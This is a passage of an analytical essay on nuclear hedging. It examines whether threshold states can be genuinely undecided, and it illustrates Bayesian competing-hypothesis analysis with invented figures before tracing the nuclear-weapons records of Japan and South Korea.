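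Written plans are likely to cause confusion. Levite and Dalton expect a threshold state to have a plan that covers how to build a weapon but leaves open whether to build one. Hospitals have plans for evacuating patients without intending to evacuate them, but a spy who found a similar plan in a nuclear ministry could understandably report that the state had decided to build a weapon.

Some hedgers may well have a real conditional plan, like the one sealed in Astria's safe. Any state that turns out to have had one can't be counted toward premise 3.

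### How many hedgers were undecided

Outcomes alone can't establish premise 3. A state that built up its capability but never made a bomb may have been undecided throughout. It may also have decided to build one and been unable to, decided to build one and then changed its mind, or decided early on never to go further. Levite and Dalton's 21 explorers include states of several of these kinds, so the length of the list doesn't show how common indecision is.

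Hindsight may not help much either. Grabo's *Strategic Warning*, an article for intelligence analysts, discusses China's entry into the Korean War. China warned through the Indian ambassador on October 3, 1950 that it would intervene. American and allied troops first met Chinese forces on October 26, but China did not launch massive attacks until late November. Grabo thought military reasons explained the delays, but could not prove it, and conceded that China might not have irrevocably decided on war when it gave the warning. If the date of a decision to enter a major war can remain uncertain long afterwards, it is unwise to be confident about what a cabinet had privately decided in a year when nothing happened.

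Still, there is better evidence than outcomes. Officials sometimes state their aims, as Taiwan's did. Intelligence agencies sometimes conclude that a government is undecided. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Top 4 threats against America*, James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, told senators in 2012 that Iran had not decided to go ahead with a weapon, and the agencies wrote in their assessment that they did not know whether it eventually would. Internal records and later testimony from Japan, South Korea and Iran bear on the premise more directly. The word "many" in premise 3 matters because the argument would have little practical use if undecided hedgers were rare.

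### Why the indicators look alike

Hedgers and hidden deciders need many of the same plants, materials and experts, and both have reason to keep them secret. Grabo describes a similar pattern in preparations for war. Outsiders notice large troop movements and stockpiling, which often begin weeks or months ahead. Once these are complete, the enemy can attack more or less when it likes, and the final orders require so little visible activity that outsiders seldom detect them in time. In the same way, outsiders can detect enrichment plants more easily than a decision to build a weapon.

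The comparison is limited because troops can carry out an order to attack within hours, whereas a decision to build a weapon starts months of further work, some of which may leave traces that hedging would not. Premise 4 is therefore most likely to hold for indicators of the material and the general skills, and for the period just after a decision.

The usual mistake with indicators of this sort is to ask only whether the evidence fits the suspicion. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts, recommends comparing all the reasonable explanations at once. His example, in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, is a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause it. He suggests that analysts ask how probable each piece of evidence would be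 if each explanation in turn were true.

A second invented example applies this to an unnamed state with an enrichment program. An analyst at first assigns a probability of 0.5 that the program is purely civil, 0.4 that the state is an undecided hedger and 0.1 that it has secretly decided to build. The analyst then learns that the state is enriching far more uranium than its reactors need. The probability of this is 0.1 if the program is purely civil, 0.8 if the state is an undecided hedger and 0.9 if it has secretly decided to build. To apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the analyst multiplies the two numbers for each explanation and divides each result by the sum of the three products, which is 0.46.

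| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of the indicator | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 11% |
| Undecided | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 70% |
| Decided | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 20% |

The surplus enrichment has raised the probability that the state has decided from 10 to 20 percent, but the state is still far more likely to be undecided.

Another analyst has the same information but never considers that the state might be undecided. That leaves only "civil" and "decided", whose starting probabilities rescale to 0.83 and 0.17. After the same indicator, this analyst puts "decided" at 64 percent. This analyst would tell the president that the state has probably decided to build a bomb, while the first would say it probably has not, even though they agree on every number they share.

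The indicator misleads the analyst who considers only two explanations because it favors "decided" over "civil" by 9 to 1, but favors "decided" over "undecided" by only 0.9 to 0.8, or 1.125 to 1. More evidence of the same quality makes the disagreement worse. If a second, independent indicator has the same probabilities, the analyst who left out "undecided" goes up to 94 percent for "decided", while the analyst who included it reaches only 24 percent. It would take twelve such indicators for "decided" to overtake "undecided", and real indicators are seldom independent, since one large enrichment program will produce several of them at once.

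Analysts can easily leave out an explanation. Heuer cites psychological research showing that people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities. Gareth Porter quotes Thomas Fingar, a former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, who recalled that nonproliferation specialists had become predisposed to infer that the malign explanation was the most likely. He said regional experts tended to offer a wider mix of assessments.

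A skeptic may rightly object that the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 assume what premise 4 is supposed to show. If hidden deciders showed the indicator nine times as often as hedgers, it would separate the two well. But there are reasons to expect hedgers to show it more often. A hedger that wants to deter enemies through doubt has a motive to make its progress visible, while a state that has decided to build in secret has a motive to hide it. If the hidden decider showed the indicator with probability 0.6, surplus enrichment would favor "undecided" over "decided" by 4 to 3, although it would still favor both over "civil". Iraq shows the danger of taking alarming displays at face value. In Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, Treverton suggests that analysts should have asked whether Saddam Hussein feared his neighbors more than he feared the United States, and so might boast of weapons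 he did not have.

The result also depends on premise 3. If the starting probability of "undecided" were 0.04 instead of 0.4, and "civil" and "decided" kept their ratio of five to one, the careful analyst would put "decided" at 56 percent after the first indicator. The careless one would still say 64 percent, which would not be far wrong. So the similarity of the indicators causes serious error only if a good share of the states under suspicion are undecided.

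Heuer's method suggests another objection, since he asks whether analysts should combine two hypotheses when little or no evidence distinguishes them. Combining "undecided" with "decided" gives an 89 percent probability that the program has something to do with weapons. That may be all an inspector needs to choose which country to visit, but a government considering an air strike also needs to know that nearly four-fifths of that 89 percent comes from the possibility that the state is undecided.

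### What better spying could find

One objection to the conclusion is that a decision nobody has found may simply be well hidden. Kent's article is about such a case. On September 19, 1962, American intelligence issued an estimate of the Soviet military buildup in Cuba. The analysts treated the choice to send light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles as still open, depending on how Moscow thought Washington would react, and they judged longer-range missiles to be incompatible with Soviet policy. Moscow had decided months earlier to send those longer-range missiles. The Americans had no information that pointed to the decision, and Kent could find only two or three later reports, among well over a thousand, that should have made the analysts reconsider.

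Such failures are to be expected. In *Iran* (2013), a commentary for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Robert Jervis sees no reason why those who look for secrets should have a major advantage over those who hide them. Heuer adds that analysts should not dismiss deception because they see no sign of it, since a well-planned deception would leave few signs. The undecided hedger argument therefore doesn't justify concluding that a government is undecided just because analysts have found no evidence of a decision.

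Agencies can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Jervis recalls that before the invasion of Iraq, the CIA knew it was seeing relatively few signs of weapons programs and attributed this to Iraq's efforts at concealment. If an agency treats signs of a program as evidence of a decision, and a lack of signs as evidence of a well-hidden decision, nothing could persuade it that no decision exists. An agency that takes indecision seriously has at least one other explanation for the lack of signs.

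An intelligence agency may also shift its effort to questions that have answers. In *Preparing for a Nuclear Iran*, Rovner (2005) regarded Iran's intentions as essentially unknowable and urged the CIA to work more on other questions. These included whether scientists could identify the distinctive signature of material from Iranian facilities, so that Iran could not pass it to others anonymously, and whether Israel could destroy those facilities. The advice is sensible, but one of Rovner's reasons for it is weaker than the argument that there may be no intent to find. He says that discerning motives is hard especially because foreign leaders can always change their minds. But a decision that leaders may reverse next year is still a fact this year, and a spy could report it. Kent had distinguished the two possibilities, noting that Soviet leaders might have no plan at all or might have one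 that they would drastically alter within a year.

A cautious government might prefer to avoid the problem by treating every hedger as a hidden decider. Kent considered this kind of worst-case estimate tempting and dangerous. He thought the audience would either tire of the alarms and ignore the one that mattered, or become frightened and adopt a badly mistaken policy. Acting on such an estimate could also push a hedger toward a decision it had not made. Levite and Dalton point out that some threshold states threaten to go further if others attack their nuclear program, and that overestimating such a state's aims can provoke sanctions, sabotage or strikes that strengthen those who want to speed up the program.

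### Hedging as an intention of its own

The most damaging objection accepts most of this but holds that an undecided hedger does have a hidden intent. Levite's 2002 article treated hedging as a national strategy between pursuing nuclear weapons and rolling a program back. Governments adopt such strategies deliberately. Levite and Dalton call the threshold a "willful pursuit" of a weapons option. On their account, a threshold state intends to reach the threshold, has a program of work for getting there and has some idea of how to exploit its position. The government ordered and funded this work, and much of it may be secret. A spy who obtained the documents would find an intention in Bratman's sense, not just a wish.

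Indicators can also detect this intention. In the invented example, surplus enrichment raised the probability that the program was more than civil from 50 to 89 percent. Levite and Dalton propose improving on such rough evidence. Besides checking that a state's declarations are correct and complete, they would ask whether the scale and order of its activities fit the stated purpose, and whether activities that look separate together form a known route to a weapon. They would also check for the safety, environmental and liability arrangements that a real civil program normally has. These methods distinguish a civil program from a weapons option without anyone having to guess what a cabinet will do later.

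The intention to hedge also matters to other states. A neighbor three months from a weapon leaves them far less time to respond than one five years away, even if both are equally undecided. The reasons for hedging matter as well. Jervis argues that the most important question about Iran is whether it sought at least a threshold capacity to dominate its region or because it feared the United States, since firm containment suits the first motive and reassurance the second. The motives of Iran's leaders are facts about the present, however hard they are to learn. On this view, the undecided hedger argument shows only that analysts should have been looking for an intent to hedge, which does exist, instead of an intent to build.

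The objection is right that "no hidden intent" is too strong, since a hedger may conceal that it intends to keep the option of building weapons. But discovering that intent does not show whether the state will build them. Levite and Dalton themselves accept that even when analysts have credibly established that a state means to reach the threshold, that aim "might still conceal the ultimate goal".

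In the option-value example, discovering that a government is hedging would reveal little about whether it will build weapons. Suppose a spy copies every document in the ministry and proves that the government is hedging on purpose. Hedging was the best policy for any probability of the threat between about 2 and 62 percent, so even an outsider who knew all the payoffs could conclude only that the government's estimate lies in that range. If the estimate is accurate and the government builds whenever the threat comes, the chance that it will build lies in the same range. A state with a 5 percent chance of building and a state with a 50 percent chance could therefore have the same plants and the same written policy. An election in an allied country could also raise a state's chance from 5 to 50 percent without any change to that policy.

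How much this matters depends on what the outsider has to decide. A government that wants to limit its neighbor's enrichment can act on proof of hedging alone, because it objects to the neighbor being close to a weapon. A government considering bombing the plants because it believes a weapon is coming also has to estimate how likely the neighbor is to face a threat that would make it build one, and how much the bombing would add to that likelihood.

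## What Japan's governments decided about nuclear weapons

Japan is Vipin Narang's leading example of an insurance hedger, and its officials left an unusually full record of their views on nuclear weapons. One prime minister declared defensive nuclear weapons constitutional in 1957, and another told an American president in 1965 that Japan ought to have nuclear weapons. An intelligence office commissioned studies of whether Japan could build them, and the Foreign Ministry's planners recommended keeping the means to do so. Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976. Whether any of this amounted to a decision depends on who was speaking and whether others in the government had to follow what they said.

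### The constitution and the atomic energy law

In May 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi told a parliamentary committee that the constitution permitted nuclear weapons. The constitution renounces war, but government lawyers hold that it allows the minimum force Japan needs to defend itself, and a small nuclear weapon could in principle fall within that minimum. *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)* (Hughes, 2007) shows that later governments kept to this reading. The head of the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which advises the government on the law, confirmed it in 1965. The Defense Agency wrote it into doctrine in 1970, and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe repeated it in 2006.

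This reading of the constitution rules out weapons useful only for destroying another country, such as intercontinental missiles. But the limits have changed before. In 1952 officials considered fighter jets unconstitutional, and Japan later bought them.

Kishi's statement was a legal opinion about what a cabinet may do, not an instruction to do it. The Atomic Energy Basic Law of 1955, by contrast, restricts nuclear work to peaceful purposes and binds the government as well as the power companies. But parliament can amend the law by the normal procedure, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which sees that nuclear planning conforms to it, cannot veto amendments. Hughes concludes that Japanese leaders made sure the law would not seriously obstruct a bomb. They may have had another reason to defend Kishi's reading of the constitution, since calling one kind of weapon unconstitutional would make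 it easier for opponents to challenge the rest of the armed forces.

### Sato's remark to Johnson

China tested its first atomic bomb on October 16, 1964, during the Tokyo Olympics, and Eisaku Sato became prime minister three weeks later. In January 1965, according to the American record quoted by Hughes, Sato told President Lyndon Johnson outright that "if the Chicoms [Chinese communists] had nuclear weapons, the Japanese should have them." He had made the same point to the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, on December 29.

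Yet Sato also assured Johnson that Japan would not acquire nuclear weapons, and Johnson promised American protection in return, according to Toshimitsu Kishi's *Deliberations on Japanese Nuclear Policy During the Sato Administration* (2018). The two accounts are compatible if Sato's remark expressed a wish rather than a plan.

Sato may also have hoped that the remark would draw a firmer promise from Johnson. That is conjecture, but there is better evidence that Foreign Minister Taro Aso did something similar when he called for a public debate on nuclear weapons after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. He later said that Japan's most important task had been to confirm the American commitment, and that a visit by the US secretary of state had achieved this.

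### The studies that followed China's test

The Cabinet Research Office, an intelligence agency directly under the cabinet, commissioned at least 17 reports on nuclear questions between 1963 and 1970. Minro Shigaki, who headed several of its divisions, told Toshimitsu Kishi that the office chose the subjects and experts itself, in secret and without input from the Prime Minister's Office. The existence of these reports is therefore poor evidence of what the prime minister wanted, although some reached him. Several had little to do with a Japanese bomb, including the first three, which concerned the protest movement against visits by American nuclear submarines.

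Kei Wakaizumi, a scholar of international politics, finished the first study of China's bomb six weeks after the test. He thought the case for a Japanese bomb was logical, since China might one day be able to strike the United States, which would make American protection less reliable. But Japan would need a large arsenal that could survive an attack, and he judged that it could not afford one. He also expected opposition from the public and from Washington. He advised Japan to rely on the United States and to retain a latent ability to build nuclear arms in case they became unavoidable. He wrote that Japan should demonstrate that ability through peaceful nuclear energy and satellites launched on Japanese rockets.

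Wakaizumi recommended a hedge of the kind Levite later defined, including letting others see it. The office printed 200 copies of the report and sent some to the Prime Minister's Office, and Toshimitsu Kishi finds it hard to believe that the report did not influence Sato. However, the recommendation came from one professor and was not binding.

In March 1967 the political scientist Teiji Yabe and Kiichi Saeki, a former head of the National Defense College, briefed Sato in person. They seem to have handed him a report, of which only the first seven pages survive. It advised against a Japanese bomb, partly because building one would look like distrust of the United States and could undermine the alliance. It also advised the government to review its policies in case American nuclear weapons had to enter Japan. Nine months later Sato announced a policy that ruled out letting them in, so he did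 not follow all of their advice.

The best-known study came from four specialists who began meeting in January 1968: the nuclear chemist Hidetake Kakihana, the political scientists Yonosuke Nagai and Michio Royama, and the journalist Hisashi Maeda. Kakihana was the main author of the first part, completed that September, which covered technology and cost. It found that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs fairly easily, though it had no reprocessing plant yet and its reactors were under international inspection. The group estimated that a bomb would take six years and at least four test explosions, and that a missile guidance system would probably take at least eight years. A modest force would cost about 61 billion yen a year for ten years, and a small but advanced one about 202 billion. The first part left open whether Japan should build such a force.

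Royama wrote most of the second part, which followed in January 1970. He concluded against a Japanese bomb because it would leave the country no safer. Half of Japan's population and its main industries lay in a single coastal belt, so even one hydrogen bomb there would do intolerable damage. Japan had no diplomatic relations with China, and therefore no channel for managing a crisis. A Japanese bomb would also alarm China and make Washington and Moscow suspicious.

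The newspaper Asahi Shimbun revealed this study in 1994, and many readers took it as proof of secret research on a bomb. Toshimitsu Kishi rejects that view. Royama published the second part in a book in March 1970, the office printed it in its own journal two months later, and neither part was stamped secret. Kishi believes the office wanted to persuade the public to accept a policy the government had already chosen. But Royama, looking back, thought the office had withheld the study because it could not predict whether the conclusions would favor nuclear weapons.

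If Royama was right, at least one part of the government regarded whether to build nuclear weapons as an open question in 1968. The foreword supports Toshimitsu Kishi's view, since it treats Japan's future as a non-nuclear state as settled. Whichever of them was right, a foreign agency that had learned in 1968 that scientists were estimating the cost of warheads for Japanese intelligence would probably have reported a weapons program. But a government considering renouncing nuclear weapons has as much reason to order such a study as one considering building them.

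### The three non-nuclear principles

Sato told parliament in December 1967 that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, manufacture them or permit their introduction into the country. He had meant to rule out only manufacture and possession, and his party's General Council added the ban on introduction for reasons that remain obscure. In January 1968 he made the three principles part of a wider policy that also relied on American nuclear protection. The lower house adopted the principles by resolution in November 1971, to break a deadlock with the opposition over the terms on which the United States would return Okinawa.

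A resolution of this kind expresses the will of the chamber but has no legal force. Hughes also doubts that Sato believed in the principles. Sato's secretary, Minoru Kusuda, later wrote that Sato had wanted to start a debate about defense in the nuclear age, not to endorse the principles.

Japan probably broke the third principle during the Cold War. Wakaizumi, Sato's secret envoy in the Okinawa negotiations, later said that the two governments had secretly agreed to let American nuclear weapons back onto the island in an emergency. The aircraft carrier USS Midway may also have kept nuclear weapons on board at its home port, Yokosuka. So a reassuring public statement can mislead outsiders as much as an alarming private one. But the secret dealings concerned American weapons and are not evidence that Japan planned to build its own.

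### The diplomats' papers and the treaty

Some Japanese diplomats were more interested in a Japanese bomb than the principles suggested. In February 1969 Foreign Ministry planners met West German counterparts, including Egon Bahr, to discuss the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which neither country had yet signed. In 2010 the broadcaster NHK reported, partly from German records, that the Japanese planners had talked about circumstances in which Japan might need nuclear weapons. The ministry investigated and could not rule out that its officials had said something like this. The planners were exploring an idea and had no power to commit Japan.

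Later that year, a committee of deputy directors-general from each of the ministry's divisions put a similar idea in writing in *An Outline of Japanese Foreign Policy*, meant as a basis for planning into the 1970s. In Hughes's translation, Japan would not hold nuclear weapons "for the present" but should "always maintain the economic and technological potential" to make them, and should not let others restrain it. The planners also wanted Japan to remain able to bring in American tactical weapons without unnecessary upheaval at home. Kumao Kaneko, an official who helped prepare the paper, told Hughes that keeping the option to build nuclear weapons had significant support in the ministry and in parliament.

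The phrase "for the present" shows that these officials wanted to put off the choice, and the rest of the sentence shows that they wanted to be able to make it later. The sentence names no condition under which Japan would build nuclear weapons, so it does not express a conditional intention. It comes from a planning paper by a ministry that did not run the reactors, and Hughes does not report that the cabinet ever adopted the paper.

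Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, complaining that it discriminated between countries with and without the bomb, and did not ratify it until June 1976. Officials have since described ratification as the moment when Japan gave up the option of its own bomb. Ratification is the closest thing in this record to a binding decision on whether to build nuclear weapons, and it was a decision not to build them. Japan could still reverse it, because the treaty allows withdrawal and Japan kept the technology.

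| Date | Statement or document | What it was | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Atomic Energy Basic Law | Law | The government and industry, until parliament amends it |
| 1957 | Nobusuke Kishi on the constitution | Legal opinion | Nobody; it left cabinets free to choose |
| 1964–1970 | Cabinet Research Office reports on a Japanese bomb | Studies | Nobody |
| 1965 | Sato's remark to Johnson | Private opinion | Nobody |
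| 1967 and 1971 | Three non-nuclear principles | Government policy, then a resolution | Cabinets, politically but not legally |
| 1969 | Talks with West German officials | Opinions of planners | Nobody |
| 1969 | *An Outline of Japanese Foreign Policy* | Planning paper | At most, the ministry's own planners |
| 1976 | Ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Decision | The state, unless it withdraws |

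### What Washington expected

American officials took the possibility of a Japanese bomb seriously. After talking with Sato in December 1964, Reischauer warned Washington in a now-declassified cable that the new prime minister would need more American guidance than his predecessor to keep him off a dangerous course. A secret US paper of June 1965, *Japan's Prospects in the Nuclear Weapons Field*, estimated that Japan could test a device as early as 1971 if it chose to. Three years later, Kakihana's group, which knew the Japanese industry from inside, thought Japan would still need six years to build a bomb if it decided to do so.

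Others predicted that Japan would eventually build a bomb. Hughes cites the futurist Herman Kahn, writing in 1970, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, writing in 1993, among them. By the time Hughes wrote, senior American figures including Dick Cheney and William Perry had also suggested that Japan might reconsider its position. The prediction had no date, so it cannot be conclusively refuted, but Japan has not built a bomb in the more than half a century since Kahn wrote.

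Predictions that Japan would build nuclear weapons were based mainly on its abilities and the threats around it. Both grew much as expected, but the predictions were wrong about how Japanese officials would respond. Hughes finds that after the Cold War, as North Korea worked toward a bomb and China spent more on its forces, the relevant ministries tried to strengthen the American alliance and the treaties against proliferation. On this evidence, a new threat can lead a hedger to strengthen its other protections without changing its position on building a bomb.

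### A hedge, an energy policy or a stalemate

Scholars who know this record disagree about whether Japan has been hedging. Richard Samuels and James Schoff argue in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (2013) that it has done so deliberately. They argue that Japan has long kept the ability to build nuclear weapons while choosing not to, and that its restraint depends heavily on how much it trusts American protection. They don't think the public's aversion to nuclear weapons, which commentators often call an allergy, is enough to guarantee that restraint. Wakaizumi's report and the 1969 paper fit this reading well, since both explicitly recommended such a policy.

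Hughes replies that hedging "has not been implemented as a coherent national strategy", and that the wish for secure energy better explains the plutonium program. Japan has little fuel of its own. When he wrote, 54 reactors supplied 29 percent of its electricity. Reprocessing spent fuel and burning the plutonium in fast-breeder reactors, which can produce more fuel than they use, could give Japan something close to a domestic fuel supply. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted this goal in 1956, eight years before China's test and thirteen before the Foreign Ministry's paper. Japan also paid for oil exploration and energy efficiency for the same reason.

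The energy explanation can also account for the most suspicious fact about the program, that Japan has separated more plutonium than it can use. Those in charge had promised to hold only what the country needed. According to Hughes, they failed because of construction delays, including delays to the reactors meant to burn the plutonium. Japan's explanation is more credible than Iran's similar one for surplus enrichment, because Japan had dozens of working reactors and inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that its program was civilian.

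The plan's early date does not rule out a weapons purpose, because a program that began for energy can acquire a second one. Some officials who wanted to keep the weapons potential may have valued the reprocessing plants for that reason. Japan also stayed committed to plutonium fuel after other governments that had once shared its enthusiasm gave it up. Hughes himself allows that the evidence does not wholly exclude hedging, mainly because successive cabinets left open the constitutional option of acquiring nuclear weapons.

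Jacques Hymans offers an explanation for Japan's persistence with reprocessing that doesn't require a weapons motive. In *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011), he argues that the number of bodies able to block a change in Japanese nuclear policy, including ministries, regulators, power companies and local governors, has grown since the 1950s. A major change needs the agreement of many of them, so the existing policy, whatever it is, becomes harder to leave as their number grows. On this view, much the same obstacles kept Japan from ending reprocessing and would make it hard to start a weapons program.

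Hughes and Hymans disagree about how freely a Japanese leader could pursue the bomb. Hughes thought reforms had concentrated power in the prime minister and the cabinet, so a leader who wanted the bomb would be freer to pursue it than earlier leaders had been. Hymans's argument is stronger for the civil program, where the power companies own the reactors and governors can cause problems over their sites. It is weaker for a small military project that a frightened cabinet started in an emergency, using material already in the country. A secret decision in peacetime is still unlikely, because so many people outside the cabinet would have to know about it and go along.

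The most useful evidence on what Japan would do in an emergency is a Defense Agency study of 1994–95. The agency's top civil servant, Shigeru Hatakeyama, requested it as part of a wider review of strategy after the Cold War. The planners first assumed that neighboring countries were seeking nuclear weapons while the American alliance remained sound, and they advised against a Japanese bomb. They then considered what they called the worst case, in which the alliance no longer existed and the treaties against proliferation had collapsed. They still advised against a bomb, because Japan is small and crowded and depends on trade, which requires international stability.

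The agency's senior planners would probably have known of any settled plan to build nuclear weapons if the alliance failed, and they recommended against building them. The public seemed to agree. In a 1999 poll that asked what Japan should do if the alliance dissolved or lost its meaning, only 7 percent wanted an independent bomb. However, the study was not formal policy, and a cabinet that had lost its ally might ignore both the planners and the poll. This is good evidence against a conditional intention in 1995 but much weaker evidence about what Japan would do today.

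### The Takaichi government's review

Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, had long wanted to revise the third non-nuclear principle, which bans introducing nuclear weapons into Japan. In June 2026 her junior coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, called for a "realistic review" of the ban. The Mainichi newspaper reported that the Prime Minister's Office had encouraged the party to go further, and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, repeated the report in *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026). One reason for seeking a review was that the United States is developing a nuclear-armed cruise missile for its submarines, which might one day call at Yokosuka.

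On October 14 Takaichi told a parliamentary committee that the government still upheld the three principles but that their wording was open to discussion. The government plans to rewrite its three main security documents by the end of the year, including the National Security Strategy, which currently promises to observe the principles. By November the government was considering a text that would keep the principles but allow nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026).

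The review concerns American weapons. Takaichi has rejected a Japanese bomb and nuclear sharing, in which an ally helps operate American weapons. The campaigner Akira Kawasaki, who opposes the change, concludes in *The Three Non-Nuclear Principles and Nuclear Submarines* (2026) that the only real issue is whether American ships may bring nuclear weapons into port.

The idea of an exception predates Takaichi's government. In 2010 Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada, from a rival party, told parliament that if Japan's security ever depended on letting a nuclear-armed American ship make a temporary port call, the government of the day would have to decide, stake its political future on the decision, and explain it to the public. Later governments accepted this answer, and Takaichi's is inclined to write its substance into the new documents.

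Okada's formula leaves the decision on whether to let the ships in until the emergency arises, so Japan has an option rather than a plan. Putting the formula into the National Security Strategy would make the option more official and perhaps easier to use. The option would become a conditional intention only if the new text specified in advance what the government would do.

In *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording* (2026), Sun Langchen of China's state-run Global Times quotes an unnamed Chinese expert who calls the change "an attempt to conceal its true intent". The expert says that intent is to dismantle Japan's postwar limits on nuclear policy. Takaichi had publicly argued for loosening the third principle before she took office, so that aim was already largely public. The article offers no evidence of a plan for a Japanese bomb.

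Opposition at home has been considerable. Japan Today's *76% in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* describes an August poll in which 77 percent also opposed nuclear sharing. In Takaichi's first year, local assemblies sent the upper house nearly 300 opinions in favor of the principles. Citing Japanese media, *Japan's Push to Revise Its Security Documents Draws Criticism* (China News Service, 2026) reports that several members of her own Liberal Democratic Party were wary of an exception at a party meeting on December 1. *Japan Plans to Revise Its Three Security Documents This Year* (CCTV News, 2026) reports that an expert panel also seemed likely to favor keeping the principles, while noting that some people want to discuss the third. The government aimed to finish revising the documents by December 18. On December 6, the ruling party's policy chief, Takayuki Kobayashi, would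 say only that he had not excluded an exception.

This resistance gives Hymans some support, because a determined prime minister has had trouble changing even the wording of a non-binding principle about another country's weapons. But most of her critics have no formal veto, and the number who do can fall. The government is also considering removing the principles from the preamble to its rules on arms exports. An official quoted in Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) explained that the text dated from the coalition with Komeito, which is cautious about such exports and no longer shares power.

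The coalition is also discussing nuclear-powered submarines, whose reactors would need enriched uranium. Such a military program could give analysts another ambiguous indicator of weapons intent, as Brazil's did.

A survey for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington found that most of Japan's strategic elite oppose acquiring nuclear weapons (Govella 2026, *Behind the Headlines*). Their views could shift if South Korea built a bomb or the United States reduced its forces in the region. Either change could trigger a debate, but the survey can't show how it would end.

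### An option without an order

An analyst checking Japan against a list of indicators would find reprocessing, surplus plutonium, a satellite launcher, studies of bomb-making and a prime minister who said his country should have nuclear weapons. Some officials also wrote explicitly about keeping the option to build them. Nobody has found an order to build them, or a plan to build them if a stated condition were met.

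That absence is stronger evidence in Japan than it would be in a closed dictatorship, because many of Japan's nuclear secrets have come out, though slowly. The Kakihana and Royama study and the Foreign Ministry's 1969 paper reached the newspapers after about 25 years, and the talks with the West Germans after 41. A cabinet plan from the past two decades could still be secret, though it would contradict what the Defense Agency's planners advised in 1995 and what Takaichi says now.

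Between China's first nuclear test in 1964 and Japan's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976, Japan looks very much like an undecided hedger. Influential officials wanted the option of building a nuclear weapon, the prime minister had at least some wish for one, and the government made no commitment that required building one. The years since 1976 are harder to classify. Japan is still a hedger if Samuels and Schoff are right, and so supports the claim that many hedging states are undecided, but if Hughes is right, it has had latency without a strategy behind it and is not a hedger.

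## What South Korea's governments decided about nuclear weapons

South Korean president Park Chung-hee, a general who took power after a coup in 1961 and ruled until his assassination in 1979, started a secret nuclear weapons program in the 1970s and suspended it under American pressure. Historians have found no Japanese prime minister who ordered such work. In 2004 the South Korean government disclosed laboratory experiments that it said had taken place without its knowledge. Since 2023 South Koreans have argued openly about whether to build a bomb, or at least acquire the means to build one. The country seems to have decided to seek a weapon at one time and been undecided at others, so its record can show whether the outward signs changed when the decision did.

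### Park's order

Park doubted that the United States would go on defending his country. In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw a division of 20,000 soldiers, nearly a third of the American force in South Korea. The historian Se Young Jang considers this withdrawal a major catalyst for Park's decision (cited in Burr 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, an annotated collection of declassified documents). The collapse of South Vietnam in 1975 may have strengthened his resolve.

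The fullest account of what Park ordered is a June 1978 CIA study, which *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) compares with other sources. From 1972 a lone physicist, helped by an explosives technician, worked on a weapon design at the Agency for Defense Development, the military's research body. In December 1974 Park authorized a larger design effort, which became part of Project 890. The project had separate teams for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads. The nuclear warhead team had about fifty people and apparently made little progress, because they quarreled and lacked the necessary skills. The missile team grew to more than 250.

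Park made the decision alone, after a briefing that the CIA described as non-specific. He put people to work on a warhead, but by 1978 nobody in his government had written a study of the advantages and drawbacks of having nuclear weapons. Japan's intelligence office, by contrast, had commissioned a series of reports, though nobody in Japan had started on a bomb. The CIA called Park's planning "erratic, even haphazard". It thought the research agencies exaggerated their abilities in order to get money and operated "essentially as unguided rockets".

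### What Washington detected

In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior Korean defense planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. The embassy admitted that its only evidence was the Koreans' growing independence in defense matters and their doubts about American commitments. American diplomats at the IAEA shared the concern and wrote of "ROK-type fence straddlers" (Republic of Korea), which would fairly describe undecided hedgers.

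By November, American officials had more definite information. According to a secret report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Park had told Korean journalists that he had directed scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. American intelligence had also learned that Seoul was negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant. The embassy then collected its evidence and found a "strong presumption" that the government had decided to begin a weapons program. Early in 1975 Richard Lawless, a CIA officer in Seoul, noted that "something is clearly afoot", according to the National Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Ambitions* (2017).

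The report to Kissinger came a month before the date the CIA later gave for Park's authorization of the design work. Park may have boasted of an order he had not yet given, or he may have given it earlier than the CIA thought, since Burr dates the start of Project 890 to the early 1970s. Korean archives are unlikely to settle which is true. The Wilson Center's *Excavating South Korea's Nuclear History* explains that they hold few documents directly about the project, so historians rely on interviews and press reports.

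Park's ambitions also far exceeded what his laboratories could do. The report to Kissinger estimated that South Korea could have a weapon by 1980 if it violated international safeguards. Two months later an interagency study, the CIA's *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development* (1975), put the time needed at ten years or more. The study estimated that South Korea could afford a small program, at about $200 million over a decade, but would struggle with the technology. An analyst considering only these technical limits would have found little reason to worry about 1977.

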